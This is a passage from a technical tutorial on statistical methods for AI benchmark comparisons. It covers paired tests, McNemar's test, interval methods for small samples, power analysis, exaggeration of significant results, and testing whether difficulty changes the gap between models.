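| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang calls these gaps minimum detectable differences, but they are the smallest observed gaps that would reach significance. A true difference must be larger than that to be detected reliably, for reasons given in the next section.

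A second example uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, to compare two training runs that began from the same model. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.09). When each run's results were averaged over five consecutive saved versions of the model, the difference was 3.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.0005), but this compares two stretches of training rather than two particular models.

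Wang found that prediction noise in the gap usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated attempts can be surprisingly useful. The evidence comes from tasks scored for correctness, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters. Averaging also makes very small gaps significant. Wang imagines two models with success probabilities of 60% and 61% on each of 100 true/false questions. One attempt per question gives a standard error of about 7 points for the gap, but enough attempts would make the 1-point difference statistically significant. That difference may still not matter, particularly as both models would get every question right by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

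Clusters can affect gaps as well as scores, but only if the difference between the models varies from cluster to cluster. A confusing passage that lowers both models' scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models learn to use unfamiliar programming interfaces, several items share an interface. The study tested the differences item by item, then checked the results by summing the differences for each interface and randomly reversing the signs of these sums 10,000 times. The two procedures agreed on all but one significance decision.

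### McNemar's test on the hard items

The 10-point gap on the hard items is 1.64 times its standard error of 6.1. If the estimated gap is normally distributed, the p-value is about 0.10. This is an approximation, but an exact p-value is easy to calculate when each model has one right-or-wrong result per item.

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the models disagree, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't favour either model. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The hard items have 14 disagreements, which split 10 to 4 in favour of the large model. Fourteen coin tosses can come out in 16,384 ways, and 1,471 of them have four heads or fewer. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 2 × 1,471/16,384, or 0.18.

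| Calculation for a split of 10 to 4 | p-value |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by its paired standard error | 0.10 |
| McNemar, normal approximation | 0.11 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.12 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.18 |
| McNemar, normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.18 |

The normal approximation to McNemar's test divides *b* − *c* by √(*b* + *c*), which gives 6/√14, or 1.60. This differs slightly from 1.64 because the test calculates the variance as if the models were equally good. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference of 6 before dividing, to allow for counts being whole numbers.

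The hard gap is not significant under any of the five calculations, but a single item could change that. If one item had gone to the large model instead of the small one, the split would have been 11 to 3, with a p-value of 0.03 from the paired standard error and an exact p-value of 0.06.

The exact test is conservative because only a few p-values are possible. With 14 disagreements, a split of 11 to 3 has a p-value just above 0.05, and the next possible split, 12 to 2, has a p-value of 0.013. An exact test at the 0.05 level therefore produces false positives only 1.3% of the time, but it misses more real differences. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. With mid-p, 11 to 3 is significant and the false positive rate rises to 5.7%, slightly above the target. Arawjo compared many tests in simulations and recommends mid-p for small evaluations.

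*NovelAPIBench* uses the exact test throughout. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tests language models' knowledge of MRI scanning, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the normal approximation with the continuity correction otherwise. Under that rule, the hard items in the running example would get the exact test and the easy items the approximation.

An interval is useful here too, and *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the formulas for an exact one. For the 14 disagreements, the interval for the share that the large model would win in the long run is 42% to 92%. The data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the small model to the large model winning eleven disagreements for every one it loses.

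### Small tasks and scores near 0% or 100%

The normal approximation works because the average of many independent scores has a nearly normal distribution (the central limit theorem). The approximation is poor with few items, and worse when nearly all of them have the same result. The score's distribution is then lopsided, and the estimated standard error is unreliable because it depends on the estimated score. A model that gets all 15 items right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its 95% interval would run from 100% to 100%.

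A model with a true success rate of 98% gets 15 out of 15 about 74% of the time, and each time the interval excludes the true rate.

Better methods exist for single scores. The Wilson interval contains every success rate *θ* within 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*) of the observed score. It uses the standard error that would apply if *θ* were the true rate, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when the observed score is 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every success rate that an exact test would not reject. A Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the data are seen. If the prior is uniform, all rates start out equally plausible, and *k* successes in *n* items give a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

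| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 60 (small model, hard items) | 18–42% | 20–43% | 19–43% | 20–43% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 75–100% | 76–99% |
| 15 of 15 | 100–100% | 80–100% | 78–100% | 79–100% |

The choice barely matters for the small model's score on the hard items, but it matters a great deal when there are 15 or 20 items and the scores are almost perfect.

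Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested interval methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 items, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed items, had the same problem. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at all four sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

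In their simulations of clustered items, the clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. For paired comparisons of two models, Bayesian intervals again did best, while normal and bootstrap intervals had far too little coverage on small datasets.

These tests somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same distribution that the methods used as a prior. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

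Arawjo's simulations from September 2026 cover 15 to 100 items and include samples from real benchmark results. The table shows how often the 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value.

| Data | Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Normal | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Artificial | Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Real benchmarks | Normal | 85% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
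| Real benchmarks | Wilson | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The normal intervals look worse on the artificial data partly because seven of its twelve success rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. On real results, the intervals are acceptable once a benchmark has about 100 items, though its easiest or hardest level may be more like the artificial cases.

For gaps between two models, Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues and prefers the Bonett–Price interval to their Bayesian one. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary item to each model's wins and two to the total, then applies the paired formula. Its coverage in the worst artificial case was 92%, against 89% for the Bayesian method, and it is much faster. But it found fewer of the real differences (20% against 24%), so the choice between them is close. Both did far better than the ordinary bootstrap, whose coverage on the artificial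 pairs was 63% at 15 items and only 89% at 100.

For the hard items, the Bonett–Price calculation uses 11 wins for the large model, 5 for the small one and 62 items in total. Its interval for the gap is −2.7 to 22.1 points, almost the same as the −2.0 to 22.0 points from the ordinary paired standard error.

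## What a non-significant result could have missed

The large model's 10-point lead on the hard items is not significant, and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 22 points. What we can conclude about hard tasks from this result depends on how likely a test with 60 items was to detect a real gap. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the true gap has a stated size. The same study can have high power for large gaps and low power for small ones, so a power figure is hard to interpret without the gap it assumes.

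### The smallest gap a task can detect

Let *δ* be the true gap and *SE* its paired standard error. A result is significant when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps are spread around *δ* with a typical error of *SE*, so

power ≈ Φ(*δ*/*SE* − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The formula leaves out the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.

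If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, the power is Φ(0), or 50%, because the observed gap would fall below the cut-off in half of all repeated studies. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, the true gap then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which is called the minimum detectable difference.

The paired standard error is √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences and *n* is the number of items. Substituting it gives two formulas, in which 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding:

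minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(*v*/*n*)

items needed for 80% power = 7.85 × *v*/*δ*²

In the running example, the variance was 0.1336 for the easy items and 0.2233 for the hard ones. The smallest gap the comparison can detect is about 5 points on the easy task and about 17 on the hard task. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes four times as many items.

| True gap | Power with 400 easy items | Power with 60 hard items | Hard items needed for 80% power |
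|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19% | 6% | 4,400 |
| 5 points | 78% | 13% | 700 |
| 8 points | 99% | 26% | 274 |
| 10 points | Over 99% | 37% | 175 |
| 15 points | Over 99% | 69% | 78 |
| 20 points | Over 99% | 91% | 44 |

The 8-point row matters most for claims about difficulty. If the large model's true lead were 8 points on both easy and hard items, the study would still find a significant gap on the easy items and a non-significant one on the hard items about 74% of the time. This pattern therefore doesn't show that size helps only on easy tasks.

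These figures use the normal approximation and keep *v* fixed as the gap changes. McNemar's exact test has less power with so few items, and would give a significant result for a true 10-point gap only about 27% of the time.

Repeated attempts at each question can partly make up for having too few questions. In Miller's version of the formula, *v* is the data variance (how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies across questions) plus each model's prediction variance divided by its number of attempts per question. In a hypothetical example with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. More attempts could never bring it below 6.6 points, because they don't reduce the data variance.

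Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap if there is no prediction noise. With the prediction noise of the 198-question example and one attempt per question, detecting the same gap would take about 3,900 questions.

### Why the hard task is usually the small one

Benchmarks tend to have fewer hard items because these cost more to write, check and run. METR, for example, spends far more to time people on an eight-hour software problem than on a ten-minute one. AI agents also tend to need more computation on long problems. The number of hard items is smaller still when a benchmark reserves the label "hard" for its most extreme items, as CANVAS did with 15% of its designs. Wang observes that leading benchmarks for agents often have fewer than 1,000 problems in total, and that Terminal-Bench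 has fewer than 100.

Most of the loss of power in the running example comes from the number of items. If the study had split its 460 items evenly, it could have detected gaps of 6.8 points on the easy items and 8.7 on the hard ones.

Wang suspects that researchers tolerate very small agent benchmarks because nobody can solve the problems by guessing. This reason has some merit. If a model solves one important open problem, that single result is enough to show that it can solve such a problem, whereas a score of 3 out of 10 on true/false questions shows nothing because guessing could produce it.

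Wang replies that a success on such a problem is very informative because it is so unlikely. But that also means the usual result is a failure, which gives the researcher almost no information. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but the average over successes and failures is only 0.08 bits. A problem with a 50% chance of success yields 1 bit every time. If models solve the problems fairly often, the problems aren't so special, and the ordinary statistical standards apply.

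The argument from guessing supports the claim that a model can solve a kind of problem, which one success can show, but benchmark studies usually claim that one model is better than another. That comparison depends on the items where the two models disagree, and those items can favour either model by chance even when the answers can't be guessed. When the weaker model solves nothing, the stronger one has to solve at least six problems to reach significance on McNemar's exact test. A model that solves 5% of such problems will solve six or more out of 60 only about 8% of the time.

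Wang thinks that smaller and harder benchmarks would have to get more information from each problem. Human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard questions because they watch how the candidate works, while a benchmark typically scores hours of an agent's work as just right or wrong.

### Published comparisons that fall short

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, gave an early warning about low power in language research. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each task in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, could detect with 80% power. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, that was 1.6 points, but the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.6 points. The average claimed improvement was also too small to detect with 80% power on two other tasks. They predicted that only 46% of the comparisons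 they collected had adequate power. They based this on typical gaps and rates of agreement between models because most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

Card and colleagues also recommend simulation when the formulas are unreliable. The researcher assumes a true gap and a rate of agreement between the models, generates thousands of artificial datasets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction. Since nobody knows the true gap in advance, they advise repeating this for a range of values.

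Larger benchmarks still have this problem because the top models on a leaderboard often have very similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measures it with a resolution ratio, which is the number of items in a benchmark divided by the number needed for 80% power if the true gap equals the observed one. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. In the running example, the ratio is 400/164, or 2.4, for the easy items and 60/175, or 0.34, for the hard ones.

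Kotawala calculated the ratio for 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks, and it was below 1 in 11 of them. Those 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points and none with gaps above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, the ratio was below 1 for four of the nine pairs with neighbouring ranks.

When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of model pairs for which the benchmark had too few questions rose to six of nine. For one pair with a 6.6-point gap, the requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621 because most of the gap came from particular subjects. With four clusters based on difficulty, all nine pairs fell short. This may mean that the gaps vary with difficulty, but the grouping is partly circular because the same ten models' results determined which questions counted as difficult.

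A gap can be significant even when its ratio is below 1, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and a ratio of 1 requires 2.80. On HellaSwag, for example, a 0.46-point gap over 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 and a ratio of about one half. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, the ratio is just the p-value in another form.

It is also only a rough guide to how many items a new study should have, because the observed gap is uncertain. In the running example, the interval for the gap on hard items includes zero and extends to 22 points. A study with a few dozen items could detect a 22-point gap, but if the true gap is zero, there is no difference to detect, however many items the study has.

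Kotawala warns about a shortcut for planning paired studies, which is to multiply a sample size for one model by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' item scores. If the starting sample size is 7.85/*h*², where *h* is the difference between the scores after a standard transformation, the shortcut gives about half the items needed. This is because it includes the variance of only one score, while the difference depends on the variance of both. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items and the correct formula gives 1,028.

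Kotawala says Cohen's textbook and the calculators G\*Power and pwr all give the smaller starting figure. This looks wrong for pwr, whose formula for two groups already includes the missing factor of two. Kotawala doesn't establish how often the mistake occurs in published work. Calculating *v* directly from the item-by-item differences avoids the problem.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran four models ten times each on ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Scores varied so much between sessions that the team ranked the models overall but declined to compare them on individual experiments. On one experiment about risky choices, a model averaged 63 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 25.

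With ten sessions per model and standard deviations of 25, a study can detect differences of about 33 points. Many of the standard deviations were nearer 10, which lowers the detectable difference to about 13 points. Fernandez and colleagues based their refusal partly on overlapping ranges of one standard deviation either side of the average. Those ranges show how much single sessions vary, but the average of ten sessions is about three times as precise as a single session. The blanket refusal therefore seems too cautious for the largest differences, though some of the averages come from far fewer than ten usable sessions.

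Fernandez and colleagues set a good example for reporting null results in their account of the tests within each session. One test checks whether a model prefers to save law-abiding pedestrians in moral dilemmas, as people do in 68% of cases. The test has six dilemmas but would need about 50 for 80% power. Only six out of six is significant, and a model with the human preference would achieve that 10% of the time. They therefore call a null result on such a test weak evidence that the model lacks the preference. They dropped another test, which had only four dilemmas, because even four out of four would not have been significant.

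### Power calculated from the observed gap

A study's power to detect the gap it happened to observe, called its "observed power", cannot show that the null hypothesis is probably true after a non-significant result. People use it this way because, if observed power were high, a real effect would probably have shown up. But *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains that, for a given test, the p-value alone determines the observed power. In a two-sided test based on the normal distribution, a p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%, 0.10 gives 38% and 0.50 gives 10%. A non-significant result in such a test can therefore never have high observed power.

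The argument also ranks evidence in the wrong order. Suppose one study has a p-value of 0.06 and another has 0.60. Their observed powers are 47% and 8%, so by this reasoning the first study supports the null hypothesis more strongly, even though its data are less compatible with that hypothesis.

The 37% power for the hard items is useful to someone planning a study, because it estimates how often 60 items would reveal a 10-point gap. It is a mistake to use it to interpret the result already obtained. The study observed that same 10-point gap, so the p-value of 0.10 already implies the 37%, which adds no new information.

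Hoenig and Heisey also object to treating the minimum detectable difference as an upper limit on the true effect. The comparison on the hard task had 80% power to detect a 17-point gap and found no significant difference, but its confidence interval extends to 22 points. The data do not rule out even a 20-point gap, which the study had 91% power to detect, because the observed gap was fairly large. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable difference to which gaps remain plausible. Equivalence tests, which a later section covers, build on this interval.

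A power calculation done after a study can still be useful. Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) criticises the habit of treating power analysis as sound before a study and suspect afterwards. The source of the assumed effect matters more than the timing. A reader who considers a 5-point gap important can calculate, without using the observed gap, that the hard task had 13% power to detect it. The study was therefore poorly designed to find a gap that matters, and the p-value alone would not show this.

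### Why significant gaps on small tasks are too large

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. On the hard items, an observed gap has to exceed 12 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. The same calculation for the 60 hard items gives:

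| True gap | Power | Average size of significant gaps | Significant gaps with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 14 points | 18% |
| 5 points | 13% | 15 points | 2% |
| 10 points | 37% | 16 points | Under 0.1% |
| 20 points | 91% | 21 points | None to speak of |

Statistically significant gaps average 14 to 16 points whether the true gap is 2, 5 or 10. A significant result from such a small task is therefore weak evidence of how large the true gap is.

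Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Previous research had linked factors such as parental age and season of birth to differences of about 2 points at most, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference between these groups to be well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a study of this size would give a significant result 6% of the time. Those significant results would overstate the difference eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Gelman and Carlin say the assumed effect should come from outside the study, because a calculation based on the observed 8 points would have made the survey look much more reliable than it was.

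In benchmark studies, unequal numbers of items can therefore create an apparent effect of difficulty. Suppose the large model's true lead is 8 points at both levels, and researchers report only significant gaps. The reported leads would average 8 points on the easy items and nearly 16 on the hard ones, so readers would conclude that size helps about twice as much on hard tasks. If researchers reported every test but took non-significant results to mean "no gap", the same models would usually seem to differ only on easy tasks.

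## Testing whether difficulty changes the gap between models

In the running example, the large model's 8-point lead on easy items is significant and its 10-point lead on hard items is not. These two test results don't show that size helps only on easy tasks, because that claim is about the sizes of the gaps, and the gap on hard items is larger.

### Comparing two verdicts

*The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) gives the best-known account of this error. In its example, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not (p = 0.32). But the difference between them, 15, has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it is not significant. Two experiments with the same true effect would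 differ by at least this much about 29% of the time.

The error can also occur when the two p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. If the two come from identical experiments, the difference between the estimates has a p-value of about 0.28.

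Unequal groups make the error more likely. In *Interaction 2*, Matthews and Altman describe a trial of a steroid given to pregnant women to prevent breathing problems in their babies. It lowered the rate of these problems by 6.2 percentage points among 529 mothers without pre-eclampsia (p = 0.021) and by 6.1 points among 66 mothers with it (p = 0.57). The p-values for these nearly identical effects differed because the first group was eight times as large.

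Equal groups don't prevent the problem. If two difficulty levels each have 80% power to detect the same true gap, 32% of studies will find it significant at only one level (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials in which a treatment worked equally well in two subgroups. Separate tests in each subgroup wrongly suggested a difference in 7–66% of the simulations, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect. A direct test of the difference did so in 5%, the intended false positive rate.

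A 2011 survey of 513 neuroscience articles in five leading journals found 157 that made a comparison of this kind. Of these, 78 tested the difference directly, and 79 only compared whether each effect was significant. The survey team was convinced that a direct test would have been significant in about a third of the 79, but couldn't tell for the rest. One famous case, according to *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, is an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game about trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game about risk alone (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

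*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticises a similar case, a study of whether language models do worse on agglutinative languages, which build words from chains of separate parts, than on fusional ones, whose endings combine several meanings. The study used regressions to support the existence of a gap, but used a different kind of test for the Goldfish family of models, concluding from a non-significant t-test that they didn't have the same gap.

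### Five spreadsheet tasks

Thorne, Ball and Lawson (2008), in *Concerning the feasibility of example-driven modelling techniques*, applied the same reasoning to difficulty. They compared two ways to specify a calculation on five tasks of increasing difficulty. One group of postgraduate students wrote spreadsheet formulas, while another wrote examples of inputs with the correct results, from which a learning algorithm could later work out the rule. The group that wrote examples was significantly more accurate only on the fifth task.

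| Task | Chi-squared statistic for the gap between groups | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 0.038 |

Thorne and colleagues concluded that examples give a significant advantage if the task is hard enough, but they didn't test whether the advantage was larger on task 5 than on the others.

The published figures allow a rough version of that test. The square root of each statistic is the size of the gap in standard errors, which is 2.05 for task 5 and 1.42 for task 4. If the standard errors are about equal, the two gaps differ by only 0.6 of a standard error. The same students did both tasks, so the errors in the gaps are probably correlated, which makes the estimated difference between the gaps more precise. But the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for the difference to be significant. Even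 for tasks 5 and 2, which are furthest apart, it would have to be about 0.8.

With the original data, the right calculation would be to subtract each student's score on task 4 from their score on task 5, then compare the average change between the groups.

Thorne and colleagues also found that the tasks differed significantly in difficulty within each group, and took this to support their conclusion. But differences in scores within each group don't support a conclusion about the gap between the groups. They then judged tasks 3 and 4 equally hard because a McNemar test found no difference. In the formula group, only six students got exactly one of these two tasks right, three on each task. The exact 95% confidence interval for that split runs from 12% to 88%, so the tasks could have differed considerably in difficulty.

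### Subtracting the gaps

The correct test subtracts one gap from the other and divides the result by its standard error. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the formula:

standard error of the change = √(*SE*(easy)² + *SE*(hard)²)

Let *e* and *h* be the random errors in the measured gaps between two models on easy and hard tasks. The error in the change from the easy gap to the hard gap is *h* − *e*, and its square is *h*² + *e*² − 2*he*. Over many repeated studies, *h*² and *e*² average to the squared standard errors of the two gaps. The product *he* averages to zero if the errors are unrelated, as they are when the two levels contain different, independently chosen items. The squared standard error of the change is then the sum of the squared standard errors of the two gaps, so the change is less certain than either gap.

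In the running example, the standard errors are 1.8 and 6.1 points, which combine to 6.4. The change is +2 points, with a 95% interval from −10.5 to +14.5 and a p-value of 0.75.

If size helped only on easy tasks, the large model's lead would fall from 8 points on easy tasks to zero on hard ones, a change of −8. If difficulty made no difference, the change would be zero. The interval includes both values, so neither conclusion follows from the data. It also includes a change of +14, which would nearly triple the lead on hard tasks. The hard items contribute 92% of the variance of the change, so most of this uncertainty comes from having only 60 of them.

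Two significant gaps can also differ significantly from each other. Suppose the lead on the hard items had been 22 points with the same standard error. Both gaps would be significant, and so would the 14-point difference between them (p = 0.03), even though the 95% intervals for the two gaps would overlap.

The formula needs an extra term when the errors in the two gaps are correlated, as they may be when a benchmark contains an easy and a hard version of each problem. With such a benchmark, the analyst should subtract the gap on the easy version from the gap on the hard version for each problem, and compute the standard error from these differences.

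Many analysts test the change in a regression instead. For the running example, the fitted equation is

score = 80 + 8 × *large* − 50 × *hard* + 2 × *large* × *hard*,

where *large* is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one, and *hard* is 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones. The last coefficient is the change in the gap. The coefficient of 8 is easy to misread as the large model's average lead, but it is the lead on easy items, where *hard* is zero. Coding easy and hard as −0.5 and +0.5 turns it into the average of the two leads, 9 points, and leaves the change at 2.

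An ordinary regression on all 920 scores treats them as independent, ignoring the pairing of the models on the same items. It also assumes that every score has the same variance, although scores vary more on the hard items. Its standard error for the change would be about 7.5 points, or 9.0 with a separate variance for each model and level. A regression on the item-by-item differences accounts for the pairing, and gives the correct 6.4 points if it allows a different variance at each level. Regressions with item effects, which a later section covers, also account for the pairing.

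### How many items the test needs

With *n* items at each level, the variance of the change is (*v*(easy) + *v*(hard))/*n*, where *v* is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The number of items needed for 80% power to detect a true change of *δ* is therefore

items per level = 7.85 × (*v*(easy) + *v*(hard))/*δ*².

Detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes 7.85 × (0.1336 + 0.2233)/0.05², or about 1,120 items per level and 2,240 in total. Detecting a 5-point gap at a single level would take about 420 easy items or 700 hard ones. The 1,120 is the sum of these two numbers because the variance of the change is the sum of the variances of the two gaps.

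| True change in the gap | Power with 400 easy and 60 hard items | Items per level for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 7,000 |
| 5 points | 12% | 1,120 |
| 10 points | 35% | 280 |
| 15 points | 65% | 125 |
| 20 points | 88% | 70 |

The study in the running example can detect a change of about 18 points with 80% power. Splitting the same 460 items evenly between easy and hard would lower this to 11 points. Adding only hard items helps at first, but no number of them would bring the minimum detectable change below 5.1 points, because the gap on the 400 easy items has its own error.

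Researchers often hear that detecting an interaction takes 4 or 16 times as much data as detecting a main effect. The main effect is the average gap between the models over both difficulty levels, and the interaction is the change in the gap from easy to hard. If *e* and *h* are the errors in the easy and hard gaps, the error of the average is (*e* + *h*)/2 and the error of the change is *h* − *e*, so the change has twice the standard error. Detecting a change as large as the average gap takes 2², or 4, times as many items. Detecting a change half that large takes 4², or 16, times as many.

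The factor of 16 comes from Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), which assumes that interesting interactions are typically half the size of main effects. Under that assumption, a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for the interaction, and significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times too large. In general, the factor is 4 × (average gap/change)². The table shows it for the leads in the running example and for three pairs of effects from Gelman's 2023 post of the same name.

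| Lead at one level | Lead at the other | Average lead | Change | Items needed, compared with detecting the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 points | 20 | 40 | The same number |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 8 points | 10 points | 9 | 2 | 81 times |

Simulation results match the formula. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), Brookes and colleagues found that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. In an earlier report, they found that detecting an interaction smaller than 20% of the overall effect with the same power would require a sample at least 100 times as large.

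Researchers who have found a gap at one difficulty level may want to test whether it disappears at another. If it does, the change is as large as the original gap but has twice the variance, so each level needs twice as many items as the original study had. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, keeping the original number per group lowers the power from 80% to 51%. If the gap shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, each level needs about four times the original number of items.

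*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, seems to contradict all this, because interactions were as easy to detect as main effects in its simulations of simple experiments. But it codes each variable as −1 or +1 and gives the interaction the same regression coefficient as the main effects. For models and difficulty, this means a gap of zero at one difficulty level and twice the average gap at the other, as in the 0-and-40 case in the table. The mathematics is therefore the same, and the disagreement is about how large interactions tend to be.

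How much the gap between AI models changes with difficulty remains an empirical question. When every model gets the easy items right, it is plausible that a gap exists only on the hard ones. When two models differ by a few points at every level of difficulty, the gap is likely to change by only a fraction of its average size. A benchmark large enough to rank those two models may be far too small to test whether difficulty affects their ranking or the size of the lead.

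### Difficulty as a graded variable

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" discard information if each item has a more detailed difficulty grade, such as a completion time or number of steps. The analyst can instead fit a straight line to the item-by-item differences against difficulty. The slope estimates how much the gap changes per unit of difficulty. Its standard error is approximately √(*v*/*n*)/*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difficulty grades, so the estimate is more precise when difficulty varies more.

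Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, the gap changes linearly with difficulty, and *v* is 0.1785, the average of the two values in the running example. The precision of a study with 460 items then depends on where the items fall on the difficulty scale and how the analyst uses them.

| Items and analysis | Standard error of the change from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Half at each end, difference between the gaps | 3.9 points |
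| A third at each end and a third in the middle, slope | 4.8 points |
| Spread evenly, slope | 6.8 points |
| Spread evenly, split into an easier and a harder half | 7.9 points |

When items are spread evenly across difficulty, estimating a slope instead of splitting them in half improves precision as much as adding about a third more items. The slope estimate is most precise when every item is at one of the two ends of the difficulty range. Items exactly in the middle add nothing to this estimate, as Data Colada also notes for a study with three groups, but they are needed to check whether the relationship is a straight line.

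*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, analyzed difficulty both by level and by number of solution steps. All eleven models scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, but after a correction for multiple tests the drop was significant for only one model in a t-test and for four in a test that shuffled the difficulty labels. When the models were pooled, each extra solution step raised the odds of a wrong answer by 21% (95% interval 9% to 33%). The slope was significant for only three models individually, so the clearer result seems to come more from pooling than from the finer measure of difficulty. The pooled slope describes only the overall decline, and showing that some models decline faster than others would require testing whether their slopes differ.

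*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) uses a graded measure of difficulty to test whether a gap changes, here the gap between two versions of the same economics exam problems. Language models answered the problems with and without a red herring, and in separate runs rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. The regression includes a term that multiplies the presence of the red herring by the rating minus its average, so the red herring's own coefficient is its effect on a problem of average rated difficulty. The red herring hurt performance most on problems that the models rated as easy. However, except on the very hardest problems, the ratings were barely related to the models' success, so the finding concerns perceived difficulty more than actual difficulty.

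A slope also assumes that equal steps in the difficulty grade change the gap by equal amounts. The result can therefore depend on whether the grade is completion time or its logarithm. It can also depend on whether the gap is in percentage points or log-odds, as the next section explains.

The assumption often fails for language models. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sorts students' answers into five bins by how hard they are to grade, and fits a straight line to each model's accuracy across the bins. On one dataset, OpenChat-3.5's accuracy was 67.2% in the fourth bin and 12.9% in the fifth, while Llama-3.1-8B's was already close to zero in the fourth. The gap between them therefore shrank from more than 60 points to at most 13, which a difference between their slopes would not show.

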